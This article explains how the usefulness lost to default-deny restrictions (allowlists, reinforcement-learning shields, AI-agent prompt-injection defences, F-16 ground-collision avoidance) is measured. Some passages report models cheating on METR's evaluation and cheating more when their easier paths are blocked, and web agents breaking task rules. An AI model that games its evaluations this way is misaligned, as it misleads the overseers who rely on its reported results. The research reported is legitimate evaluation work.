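# What default-deny restrictions cost in usefulness, and how that cost is measured

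## Default-deny restrictions and how their cost is counted

A default-deny restriction blocks every action except those explicitly permitted. Network firewalls have long worked this way, and engineers now apply such rules to machines and programs that choose their own actions, including learning controllers, robotaxis and AI agents that write code or handle email. With such a rule, nobody has to foresee every harmful thing the system might do. But the rule also blocks harmless, useful actions that nobody thought to permit, and if it blocks too many of them, people switch it off.

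The opposite of an allowlist is a denylist, which names what is forbidden and lets everything else through. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of antivirus software, which blocks known bad activity and permits the rest, whereas whitelisting tools "permit known good activity and block all other". "Whitelist" is the older word for an allowlist. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now uses the newer terms throughout its guidance, according to CodePath, a computing-education nonprofit.

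Default-deny rules come in several forms. An allowlist is a list of the actions, tools, places or network addresses that a system may use. For example, a public kiosk's allowlist might contain only a web browser. A shield is a component that checks each action the system proposes and blocks or replaces any that is not known to be safe. An automatic car's gearbox does a simple version of this when it engages reverse only at very low speed, even if the driver selects it sooner. A safe envelope is a region of states or conditions inside which the system may operate, such as the city zone outside which a rental scooter's motor cuts out. For automated vehicles, the envelope is called the operational design domain, and it covers the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the vehicle may drive itself.

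The forms overlap, since a shield is often what keeps a system inside its envelope. They also differ considerably in strictness. The strictest are proposals for proof-checked AI, which would run only code that comes with a machine-checked proof of safety. One measure of strictness is permissiveness, the share of possible actions that a shield or policy leaves open. Permissiveness is a poor measure of lost usefulness, because a shield could rule out nine in ten actions without making the system less useful, if all the useful actions are in the remaining tenth.

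### Why list the permitted things and not the forbidden ones

Denylists are incomplete because there are usually many ways to reach a goal and the list's author knows only some of them. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands for AI coding agents. For each of seven file operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists aimed at that operation missed at least one command that performs it. Completing a list for file reading alone would take 217 more entries on average, which Chen and Lin consider a lower bound. Some of the gaps are probably deliberate, because a command with a forbidden use often has ordinary uses that the author wanted to keep. A denylist therefore also trades safety against usefulness, but it favours usefulness wherever the author doesn't know about a command or hasn't decided whether to forbid it.

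Mistakes in an allowlist are also easier to notice than mistakes in a denylist. A gap in a denylist has no visible effect until an attacker or a malfunctioning program finds it. When an allowlist leaves out a legitimate action, somebody soon finds it blocked and complains, so the mistake tends to get fixed. But users have to find these mistakes one at a time, through false blocks (the blocking of actions that would have been harmless and useful).

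An allowlist can still let malicious programs through. The NIST handbook warns against identifying permitted programs by file name alone, since a malicious file can have the same name. It prefers a combination of digital signatures and cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents), but acknowledges that keeping such a list current may burden the organisation. It describes allowlists as most practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload, and strongly recommends them in high-risk settings where security matters more than unrestricted functionality. Allowlists therefore impose little burden when the work is predictable. A general-purpose AI agent is close to the opposite case, because people want one for jobs whose steps they cannot specify in advance.

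### The loss formula

The cost of a restriction is the difference in results when the same system attempts the same tasks without the restriction and then with it. Everything else stays fixed, including the time limit and the scoring. The result without the restriction is the unrestricted baseline. For AI agents, "the same system" must include both the model and the software that runs it as an agent, together called a model-harness bundle. Boundary-Bench, the coding-agent test from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), therefore compares each bundle only with its own unrestricted run.

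A restriction can lower the success rate in two ways. It may create a foreclosed task, which has no permitted solution however skilled the system is. Or it may leave only permitted routes that are longer or less familiar, on which the system fails more often. These extra failures are part of the detour cost, which also includes the extra time and money a longer route takes.

Let f be the share of tasks that the restriction forecloses. Let p1 be the unrestricted success rate on those tasks and p2 the unrestricted success rate on the remaining ones. Let q be the success rate on the remaining tasks once the restriction is in force. Without the restriction, overall success is the weighted average of the two groups:

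unrestricted success = f × p1 + (1 − f) × p2

With the restriction, success on the foreclosed tasks is zero by definition, so only the second group contributes:

restricted success = (1 − f) × q

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the loss:

**loss = f × p1 + (1 − f) × (p2 − q)**

In a hypothetical example, an agent gets 100 tasks, and the restriction makes 10 of them impossible. Without the restriction, the agent completes 6 of those 10 and 72 of the other 90, for a total of 78. With it, the agent completes none of the 10 and 63 of the 90. Then f = 0.1, p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.8 and q = 0.7, and the loss is 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15. That is 15 percentage points, the difference between 78% and 63%. The relative fall is larger, 15 out of 78 or about 19%. Publications quote both kinds of figure, so it is worth checking which one is being used.

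Separating the two terms is useful because they need different fixes. Adding the right permission can recover the six foreclosed successes, but making the agent more skilled cannot. A more resourceful agent, or one that knows the rules before it starts planning, can recover the nine lost on detours without loosening any restrictions.

Forbidding a task also loses no usefulness if the system would have failed it anyway. The first term is zero when p1 is zero, and it rises to at most f as the system gets better at the forbidden tasks. The second term doesn't follow this pattern and can be negative, because q can exceed p2 if the restriction prevents some of the system's own mistakes.

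The formula counts every task equally, so a firm that depends heavily on one of the ten tasks the restriction rules out should weight the tasks by their value before averaging. The 15-point difference is also noisy, because it was measured on only 100 tasks. If the two runs had used separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points. Using the same tasks removes part of that noise, because tasks that are easy or hopeless with or without the restriction cancel out. If 18 tasks succeeded only without the restriction and 3 succeeded only with it, the standard error drops to about 4.3 points. That is still large enough that a difference of a few points between two restrictions tested on 100 tasks means very little.

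### What the cost is paid in

A success rate measures only one of the burdens a restriction imposes. The practice of listing these burdens separately comes from Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). An alignment tax is any extra burden that comes from making an AI system do what people intend, and Leike, then at OpenAI, divided it into three types. A performance tax is a drop in capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, such as researchers' time and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a sufficiently aligned model is ready.

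Leike also proposed measuring lost capability in terms of computing. If a more aligned model scores lower on some capability, the tax is the additional computing it needs at run time to match the old score. A model that has to make two attempts at everything and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. This measure works well for detours, where more attempts or longer searches can often recover the lost successes. It fails for foreclosed tasks, since no amount of computing produces a solution the rules do not allow. A single figure for the tax therefore does not show whether more computing could recover the loss.

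Leike had the training of models in mind. For a restriction wrapped around a finished system, the list needs some adjustment, and four currencies cover most of what researchers have measured:

- failed tasks, both foreclosed ones and failures on detours;
- time and money, on tasks that succeed as well as on those that fail;
- human attention, when a person has to approve what the rules do not settle;
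- the labour of writing the permissions and keeping them up to date.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second in *The Verifier Tax*. They added a checker to two small open models doing simulated airline and retail customer service. The checker examined each proposed action before it took effect and sent rejected ones back for revision. Agents with the checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers usually bill, as plain agents did. Checking accounts for only part of the increase, because the design also added a planning step that the plain agents lacked.

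Default-deny restrictions can also take up people's attention, because few are purely yes-or-no. The NIST handbook describes a graylist of things not yet established as good or bad, which a system may handle by asking the user. Each question makes the restriction less strict but takes a moment of someone's attention. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measure this as human-in-the-loop load, the total number of actions needing a person's approval across the tasks the agent completes. They exclude failed tasks on the ground that a real user would stop an agent that kept repeating itself without making progress. That is reasonable, but it means the measure understates the attention people spend on tasks that fail.

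Published results omit the labour of writing permissions more often than any other burden of default-deny restrictions, perhaps because someone other than the experimenter does the work. The NIST handbook tells organisations to expect to need dedicated staff to maintain an allowlist, much as they would for antivirus or intrusion detection. A NIST glossary entry includes this upkeep in its definition of whitelisting, which combines a default-deny policy with a "clear, concise, timely process for adding exceptions". When that process is slow, leaving an entry off the allowlist leads to days of lost work.

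The handbook also recommends a trial in monitoring mode, in which the software records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. This is an easy way to find missing entries before they cause problems, but it does not measure the loss defined above. The log only shows how many actions would have been blocked, and one blocked action may make a task fail or only delay the system by ten seconds while it tries something else. Telling these cases apart requires a second run with the restriction in force.

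How large a loss is acceptable, whatever unit it is measured in, depends on how the system is used. Leike guessed that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers would switch to a cheaper rival, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research.

### Three ways to get the number wrong

The two runs being compared should differ only in the restriction, but most often they also differ in how much human help each agent gets. Several defences for AI assistants block any consequential action that text from an untrusted source might have influenced. Earlier evaluations reported that such defences reduced task completion by up to 30% on a standard benchmark. Kolluri and colleagues point out that those evaluations gave the restricted agent no human approvals, while the undefended agent could take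 any action, which amounts to a person approving everything. Neither setup matches commercial agents, which commonly stop and ask before consequential steps. A fairer comparison gives both agents the same help, for instance by reporting task completion at a fixed number of approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues build defences of this kind and so have an interest in the conclusion, but the accounting point still holds. However, if an organisation really would let the agent run unsupervised, then the unsupervised agent is the right baseline and the large loss is real. The baseline should be whatever would run without the restriction, and evaluators need to say what that is.

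**Tasks that never meet the restriction.** A restriction appears not to reduce usefulness on any benchmark where f is close to zero and the detours are short. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in AgentDojo, on which researchers have tested many defences for AI assistants. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to something it finds along the way. A defence that fixes the plan, or the set of permitted tools, before the agent has read anything would lose only about six percentage points even if it failed all six.

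Li and colleagues then wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning. With GPT-4o and no attack under way, the undefended agent completed 53.3% of them. With Tool Filter, which selects an allowlist of tools at the start from the user's request, the agent completed 8.3%. With CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program and enforces it, the agent completed none. A newer model would not solve this, because the defence would still freeze the plan, and Li and colleagues report that the defences still performed poorly with models as recent as GPT-5.1.

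The first benchmark has almost no awkward tasks and the second has nothing else, so a real office falls somewhere between them. AgentDyn also has the baseline problem, because its designers told every agent to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. That instruction suits an undefended agent better than one designed to rely on occasional approval. To predict how much usefulness a particular user will lose to a restriction, one has to estimate f on that user's own work.

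A raw success rate can count blocked harm as lost usefulness, because unrestricted agents complete some tasks in ways nobody should want. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gave web-browsing agents 375 tasks in business software and attached rules to each, such as asking before an irreversible step or staying out of certain records. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. A restriction that stopped only the rule-breaking completions would lower the raw success rate by 9.3 percentage points, all of it from completions the restriction was meant to stop.

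The remedy is to count only legitimate successes in both runs. Sah and colleagues do this by dividing the success rate into safe and unsafe success, and the loss formula can do the same if p1, p2 and q all refer to safe success. In the invented example, suppose 8 of the 78 unrestricted successes involved a violation that matters and none of the 63 restricted ones did. The loss of useful work is then 70 − 63 = 7 points rather than 15. Someone still has to decide which violations matter before applying the formula. An agent that deletes the wrong customer record has done harm, but the user may well not mind if it breaks a rule by submitting a correct form without first asking for confirmation.

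The division can also reveal poor results that a raw success rate would hide. In the airline and retail experiments, the checker caught up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings because the agents rarely found a compliant way to continue after a block. It is doubtful how far this generalises, because the models were small and the system was not a strict default-deny gate: after three rejected attempts, it let the last proposal through. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has independently replicated the result and rates its certainty as very low.

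Cheating on the test itself causes a similar error. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it scored detected cheating as failure, and went beyond the range in which METR trusts its test when it scored cheating as success. If an unrestricted baseline includes such successes, it overstates the usefulness lost to any restriction that prevents them. The bias can also run the other way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models may cheat more severely when something blocks their easier paths. If that cheating is scored as success,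 q is too high and the loss is understated. An evaluator who audits only one of the two runs for false successes will therefore overstate the loss if the baseline goes unaudited, and understate it if the restricted run does.

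## Shields on reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule for choosing its next action) to collect more reward. Early in training its choices are close to random, which is harmless in a simulator but can wreck a real robot.

A shield can prevent that damage, and the resulting loss of usefulness is unusually easy to measure because researchers can repeat the same task thousands of times and score each attempt with a single number.

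### How a shield is built

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). According to Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen's summary in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Alshiekh and colleagues wrote the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent never enters a pit". They combined the rule with a simplified model of the environment to form a game, then solved the game to find which actions to forbid. One of their test problems was a Pac-Man maze, and researchers still use simplified versions of it.

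Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how current software does the job:

1. Someone writes a model of the environment, which lists the possible states, the actions open in each state and the probability of each outcome. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety.
2. Someone states the safety rule by naming the bad states, and sets a threshold for the highest risk an action may carry. Classic shields set it to zero.
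3. The software computes the risk of every action in every state. This is the probability of ending in a bad state if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as it can. With a threshold of zero, the software can work backwards. It strikes out the bad states, then any state where every action might lead to a struck-out state, and repeats until nothing changes. The surviving states are those from which the agent can stay safe for good.
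4. At run time the shield either removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses (masking) or lets the agent choose and swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one (replacement). If no action meets the threshold, the masking version permits only the least risky ones.

Masking requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing set of available actions. Replacement works with any algorithm, but it can distort learning because the agent may attribute the result of the substituted action to the one it chose. A third option, projection, picks the safe action closest to the agent's choice. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al., 2023) compared all three on balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor, and found that replacement performed best despite being the simplest.

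Most of the work is in the first step, writing the model. Pranger and Könighofer say this takes expertise that most reinforcement-learning researchers lack, and they count this lack of expertise among the main reasons few of them use shields. Their software also lists every state explicitly, so it only works on fairly small problems.

### The cost of a detour

A small invented grid shows how a shield lowers reward. The agent starts at S and has to reach the goal, G. Cells marked X are pits, and cells marked i are icy. Each time the agent steps onto an icy cell, it has a 1% chance of sliding into the pit below before its next move.

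```
.  .  .  .  .
.  i  i  i  .
S  X  X  X  G
```

Reaching the goal earns 20 points and each step loses 1. The shortest route goes up one row, across the ice and down again, which takes 6 steps and earns 14 points. A zero-risk shield first rules out the pits, then the icy cells, because nothing the agent does on the ice removes the chance of sliding. The process then stops because every remaining cell has a move to another remaining cell. The agent has to go along the top row, which takes 8 steps and earns 12 points.

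The loss is less than 2 points because the short route sometimes fails. An agent that takes it gets across 97% of the time and averages 13.5 points, if a fall simply ends the attempt. The shield therefore lowers the average score by about 1.5 points and prevents about 3 falls in every 100 attempts. It is worth using only if each fall does more than about 50 points' worth of damage. The whole loss comes from the detour, and if the top row were a wall, the shield would make the task impossible.

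Raising the threshold removes the detour but creates another problem. With a threshold of 1%, the shield would permit each step onto the ice, because the agent could retreat to the top row straight afterwards. An agent that crosses all three icy cells then runs a total risk of almost 3%. Many practical shields check risk one step at a time like this, and Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that they guarantee no limit on the total. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models of the kind described in the first step above.)

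### How many of an agent's choices survive

Heck and colleagues wanted shields that keep the total risk under a chosen limit. They proved that, in some environments, any such shield must block some agents that would have stayed within the limit even without a shield.

When the limit on an agent's total risk is above zero, some false blocks can be unavoidable. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin toss sends an agent into the left or right room, each of which has a safe door and a door to certain failure. An agent that would take the bad door in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both always fails. When an agent in the left room tries to take the bad door, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done in the right room. If the shield permits the bad door in both rooms, it lets through an agent that always fails. If it blocks the bad door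 in either room, it blocks an agent whose total risk was acceptable. With a limit of zero, this conflict disappears, and a classic shield never interferes with an agent that would have been safe without it.

They then measured permissiveness on simulated tasks, including two drone-delivery maps and a slippery corridor with a pit. On each task they tested a greedy agent, which pursued reward and ignored safety, and a timid agent, which had learned to prefer safe choices. The log-built shield starts as a classic shield and adds choices from a record of past behaviour, as long as the total risk stays under a set limit. The table gives the share of each agent's choices that two shields let through when that limit was 20%.

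| Task and agent | Agent's risk with no shield | Choices allowed by classic shield | Choices allowed by log-built shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 2.0% | 96.8% |
| Small drone map, greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 65.6% |
| Small drone map, timid | 1.4% | 55.4% | 85.5% |
| Large drone map, greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 74.3% |
| Large drone map, timid | 1.6% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

The classic shield did so badly in the corridor because it blocks any action that could ever lead to the pit, however small the chance. The agent matters as much as the shield. On the large drone map, the classic shield allowed 16% of the greedy agent's choices and nearly all of the timid agent's. Raising the limit also allows more choices. On the same map, the log-built shield allowed 16.0% of the greedy agent's choices at a 1% limit, 25.6% at 5% and 74.3% at 20%.

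The false blocks are clearest with the timid agent on the small map. Its own risk was 1.4%, far below the limit, but the log-built shield still blocked about one in seven of its choices. Like any permissiveness figure, these shares don't measure how many deliveries the drones missed.

### Returns with and without a shield

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, trained agents to drive trains, cross a river by a bridge at night, and keep an aircraft clear of an intruder. For each task, they compared the return (the total reward an agent collects in one attempt) of three agents: one with no shield, one with a fixed shield built on worst-case assumptions, and one with an adaptive shield, which loosens as the agent takes measurements.

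| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks, low sensor noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train, regular tracks, high sensor noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

The shielded agents never crashed during training or testing. After training, the unshielded aircraft agent still crashed 25 times in 10,000 test steps.

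Percentage losses mean little here because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. A more informative measure is how much of the reward gap between no shield and a fixed shield the adaptive shield closed. It closed about half the gap on the hill and between 79% and all of it on the other tasks, although the differences between the adaptive and unshielded agents at the river and on the regular tracks are within the noise. So most of the reward lost under the fixed shields was due to their worst-case assumptions, not the safety rule itself.

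In the river task, the most extreme case, the fixed shield had no information about where the bridge was, so it blocked every crossing and made the task impossible. The agent with the adaptive shield learned to walk to the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the water until it found the bridge. Feng and colleagues also report that shielding never added more than 15% to the computing overhead of training.

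### Why some shielded agents score higher

A shield cannot improve on the best possible policy, because an unshielded agent could already follow any policy the shield permits. If a shielded agent scores higher than an unshielded one, the unshielded agent has not learned the best policy.

A shield can help an agent learn, partly by preventing failed attempts. If the chance of sliding on the icy grid rises to 10%, the short route averages 9.4 points, against 12 for the detour. An unshielded agent can learn that the detour is better only by falling repeatedly, and each fall ends the attempt before the agent has learned anything about the rest of the route. The shield also leaves fewer options to try, so the agent can spend its practice on the ones that might work.

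Pranger and Könighofer found both effects in two grid worlds, averaging over five training runs. In the first, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping on tiles near lava. Agents with shields set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1% reached high reward early in training. The unshielded agent eventually reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava. In the second, an adversary patrolled the grid and tried to catch the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught and earned low rewards throughout training.

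Galesloot and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the amount of experience. Their agents learned only from a fixed record of past behaviour, and the researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Shielded agents did better when the record was short, and the difference mostly disappeared when it was long, as one would expect if the shield compensates for poor learning. The gap was largest in a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, where the ten worst runs with a shield scored better on average than all the runs without one, at every length of record.

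However, the tasks favour the shield. In all four of Galesloot and colleagues' benchmarks, unsafe states carry a negative reward and safe states never do, so anything the shield prevents would have lowered the score anyway. They acknowledge that a shield based on worst-case estimates may block actions that offer high reward at a small risk.

### When risky behaviour pays

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) included two tasks in which the reward is close to the danger. They trained the agents with a penalty for unsafe events but left it out of the reported scores, so the scores show how much reward the agents gained by taking risks.

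In the first task, the agent chooses between two roads and follows one for 100 steps. On the risky road, it earned 9.57 points on average and reached an unsafe state in 40.1% of attempts. On the other road, it earned 5.12 points and was always safe. A shield that checked 100 steps ahead forced the agent onto the safe road, which reduced its average reward by 4.45 points, or nearly half. Shields that checked 75 steps ahead or fewer did not detect the danger, and the agent took the risky road.

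In the second task the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, which can drag it in. Brorholt and colleagues ran every version 100 times:

| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Looks 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Looks 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Looks 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Looks 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |
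| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

Dividing the reward lost by the number of unsafe attempts avoided gives the reward lost per crash prevented. This is about 11 points when going from no shield to the 6-step shield, and about 15 when extending the shield to 50 steps. It rises to about 120 points for the next extension, to 100 steps, and about 280 for the last one, so the last few percentage points of safety sacrifice far more reward per crash prevented than the early gains.

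The shield in the bottom row used the true probabilities, while the others in the table had to estimate them from the agent's experience. It allowed about as many crashes as the 100-step shield but scored 11.6 points more, so about half of the 100-step shield's lost score came from not knowing the true probabilities. The unshielded score of 30.35 matters only to a user who doesn't mind crashing nearly every time. If only safe attempts count, the shielded agents do far better.

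A classic shield also rules out any plan that deliberately uses a risk budget. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent may incur an expected cost of at most 0.5. The best policy picks each of two actions half the time and earns a reward of 0.5. A classic shield forbids the costly action, so the agent cannot find that policy.

Their own shield adjusts the probabilities of actions instead of blocking individual actions. They tested it on six simulated robot tasks against five other methods for learning under a cost limit. In a running task, it stayed under the limit and got more reward than three of the other methods. In a navigation task, it was much safer than most of the other methods but got less reward than two that repeatedly exceeded the limit. The comparison had no unconstrained agent, so it doesn't show how much the limit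 itself reduces reward.

### Shielding during training and afterwards

Engineers can train an agent under a shield from the start, or train it without one and add the shield later. The second approach is attractive when training happens in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. But the agent won't have learned to work around the shield. On the icy grid, it walks up to the ice, gets blocked, and may try the same move again, because it never needed to learn the route along the top row. If it keeps doing this, it fails at a task that an agent trained under the shield would have learned to complete with a detour of two steps.

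Conversely, an agent trained under a shield may behave badly if the shield is removed. If masking always removed the dangerous actions, the agent has no experience of what they lead to. Hamilton and colleagues examined this in a 2022 ablation study of run-time assurance, the aerospace term for a monitor that steps in to keep a system safe. An ablation study removes one component at a time to see what difference it makes. They trained agents with and without several kinds of monitor and found that agents sometimes came to depend on them. An engineer who plans to remove the shield after training should therefore test the agent without it first.

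Changing a shield can lower the performance of an agent that has adapted to it. Brorholt and colleagues recomputed their shields every 1,000 training attempts. In three of their five tasks, the reward fell temporarily after an update, with the largest drop after the first update, and then recovered as the agent adjusted to its new permissions. Some monitors avoid much of this problem by intervening only at the last moment, as the ground-collision system on fighter aircraft does.

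### Widening the permitted set

A worst-case shield treats an untried action in much the same way as one known to be dangerous. One remedy is to start with a small set of permitted actions and add to it as evidence comes in.

SafeOpt, an algorithm published by Sui and colleagues in 2015, does this for a machine with adjustable settings. It starts with at least one setting known to be safe and assumes a limit on how quickly the machine's output can change as the setting changes. Suppose the output must be at least 2, setting 10 gives an output of 5, and the output changes by at most 1 per unit. Then every setting from 7 to 13 must be safe. If the algorithm tests setting 13 and measures 6, it can extend the permitted range to 17. Real measurements are noisy, so the algorithm uses confidence intervals rather than exact values.

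The algorithm can only find the best setting that a chain of safe tests can reach. If the output dips below 2 around setting 20, the safe range stops growing just before the dip. Even if setting 30 is safe and has an output of 9, the algorithm will never test it, however many measurements it takes on the near side. The user permanently loses the difference between 9 and the best output on the near side.

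The adaptive shields in Feng and colleagues' experiments widen in a similar way. In one example, a train has to stop before a fixed point, and the shield permits acceleration only if the train could still brake in time afterwards. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the guaranteed braking rate. At 20 metres per second, a guaranteed rate of 0.5 metres per second squared gives a stopping distance of 400 metres. If measurements show that the train can reliably brake at 0.8, the distance falls to 250 metres, and the train can keep its speed for longer.

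Each measurement is noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues limit the total chance of error to one in a thousand for the hill task and one in ten million per attempt for the others. The agents learn when to use that allowance. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to robots whose friction or weight may change between attempts. The shield estimates the current conditions from recent movements and adds a safety margin based on how accurate its predictions have been.

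Heck and colleagues also built a shield that becomes more permissive during use. It blocks an unfamiliar risky choice the first time, then permits it from the next attempt onwards if the total risk would stay under the limit. In most of their tests, it ended up almost as permissive as the shield built from logs in advance. The order in which it permits choices matters, because a useless choice permitted early can use up risk allowance that a valuable one would need later. Heck and colleagues proved that updating the shield after every step could let unsafe policies through, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own, so it has to update only after an attempt ends.

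None of these methods removes SafeOpt's gap in general. The robot at the river avoided it because its lamp could reveal the bridge from dry land, which let it collect evidence about a forbidden place without entering it. Brorholt and colleagues had no such option, so on 5% of training steps they let their agents pick at random from all actions, including forbidden ones. When they restricted this exploration to permitted actions, agents in two of the five tasks missed better routes and earned less reward.

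## Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear, and then returns control to the pilot. It works like a shield whose safe envelope contains every position and speed from which the aircraft can still pull up in time. The pilot can do anything inside that envelope. The restriction prevents very little useful flying, largely because its designers set out to measure and limit interference with the pilot.

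The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. According to an Air Force text reposted by DefenceTalk, 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004 caused 24 deaths. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which can't help an unconscious pilot. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, reported that pilots who got too many needless warnings learned to ignore them or turned the system off. A Pentagon study in 2005–06 found that the accident rate hadn't changed despite the warning systems, according to Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*.

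### How the system picks its moment

Auto GCAS needs no extra sensors, because it relies on the aircraft's navigation equipment and a stored map of terrain heights. Niedober and colleagues and Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of NASA slides, describe a cycle that runs continuously:

1. The navigation equipment places the aircraft on the map.
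2. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now. This includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb.
3. The software scans the map around that path and reduces the terrain to a simple profile, keeping only the highest point at each distance ahead.
4. It adds allowances for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path.
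5. If the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot flies the recovery and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

Step 2 keeps the loss of usefulness low because the system acts only when the escape route is about to close. If it acted whenever the aircraft's present course led to the ground, it would interrupt every dive at a ground target. The pilot also gets some notice, because two arrowheads on the cockpit display move toward each other as the moment approaches. The pilot can cancel the recovery at any time.

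### Why preventing collisions comes last

Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. According to Shapiro's Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery*, the first means that the system must not cause a loss of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or its pilot. The second means that it must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation.

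The order of these aims matters when they conflict. If preventing collisions came first, the best design would keep the F-16 away from the ground. Under the actual ranking, engineers can't start every recovery a second earlier to save a few more aircraft if that would disturb ordinary missions. The system also must not start a recovery unless it is reasonably certain not to make things worse, even if a crash may follow.

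Accepting some preventable crashes may save more lives overall, because pilots can switch the system off. A design that could prevent 98 crashes in 100 would prevent only 49 if half the pilots turned it off, fewer than a design that could prevent 90 and stayed on in every cockpit. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms was the main reason they trusted it.

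### How engineers defined a nuisance

A nuisance activation is a recovery that starts before the pilot considers it necessary. To find out when pilots consider a recovery necessary, American and Swedish engineers ran flight tests in 1997. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

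Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted a recovery if it was aggressive and started no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget. The allowances for errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted recovery must all fit within it. If they total two seconds, the system must either annoy the pilot or risk starting too late. Better maps and aircraft models therefore reduce interference without making the system less safe.

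### What a larger margin takes away

A simple calculation shows how much low flying a larger margin would rule out. Suppose an aircraft is diving at speed v and angle θ, and recovers along a circular arc at 5 g. About one of those five g only holds the aircraft up, so the other four bend its path. The arc then has a radius of v²/(4g), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and the aircraft loses that radius times (1 − cos θ) in height while pulling out. Each second of margin adds another v sin θ. With a margin of t seconds, the pilot keeps control down to this height:

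**lowest height = t × v sin θ + v²(1 − cos θ) / (4g)**

The table gives the result at 200 metres per second, or about 390 knots, over flat ground. The result does not include the time the aircraft takes to roll and respond.

| Margin | Lowest height in a 10° dive | Lowest height in a 30° dive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 m | 137 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 68 m | 287 m |
| 3 seconds | 120 m | 437 m |
| 5 seconds | 189 m | 637 m |

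If an attack requires a 10° dive down to 100 metres, the pilot can fly it with a 1.5-second margin, but a 3-second margin makes it a foreclosed task.

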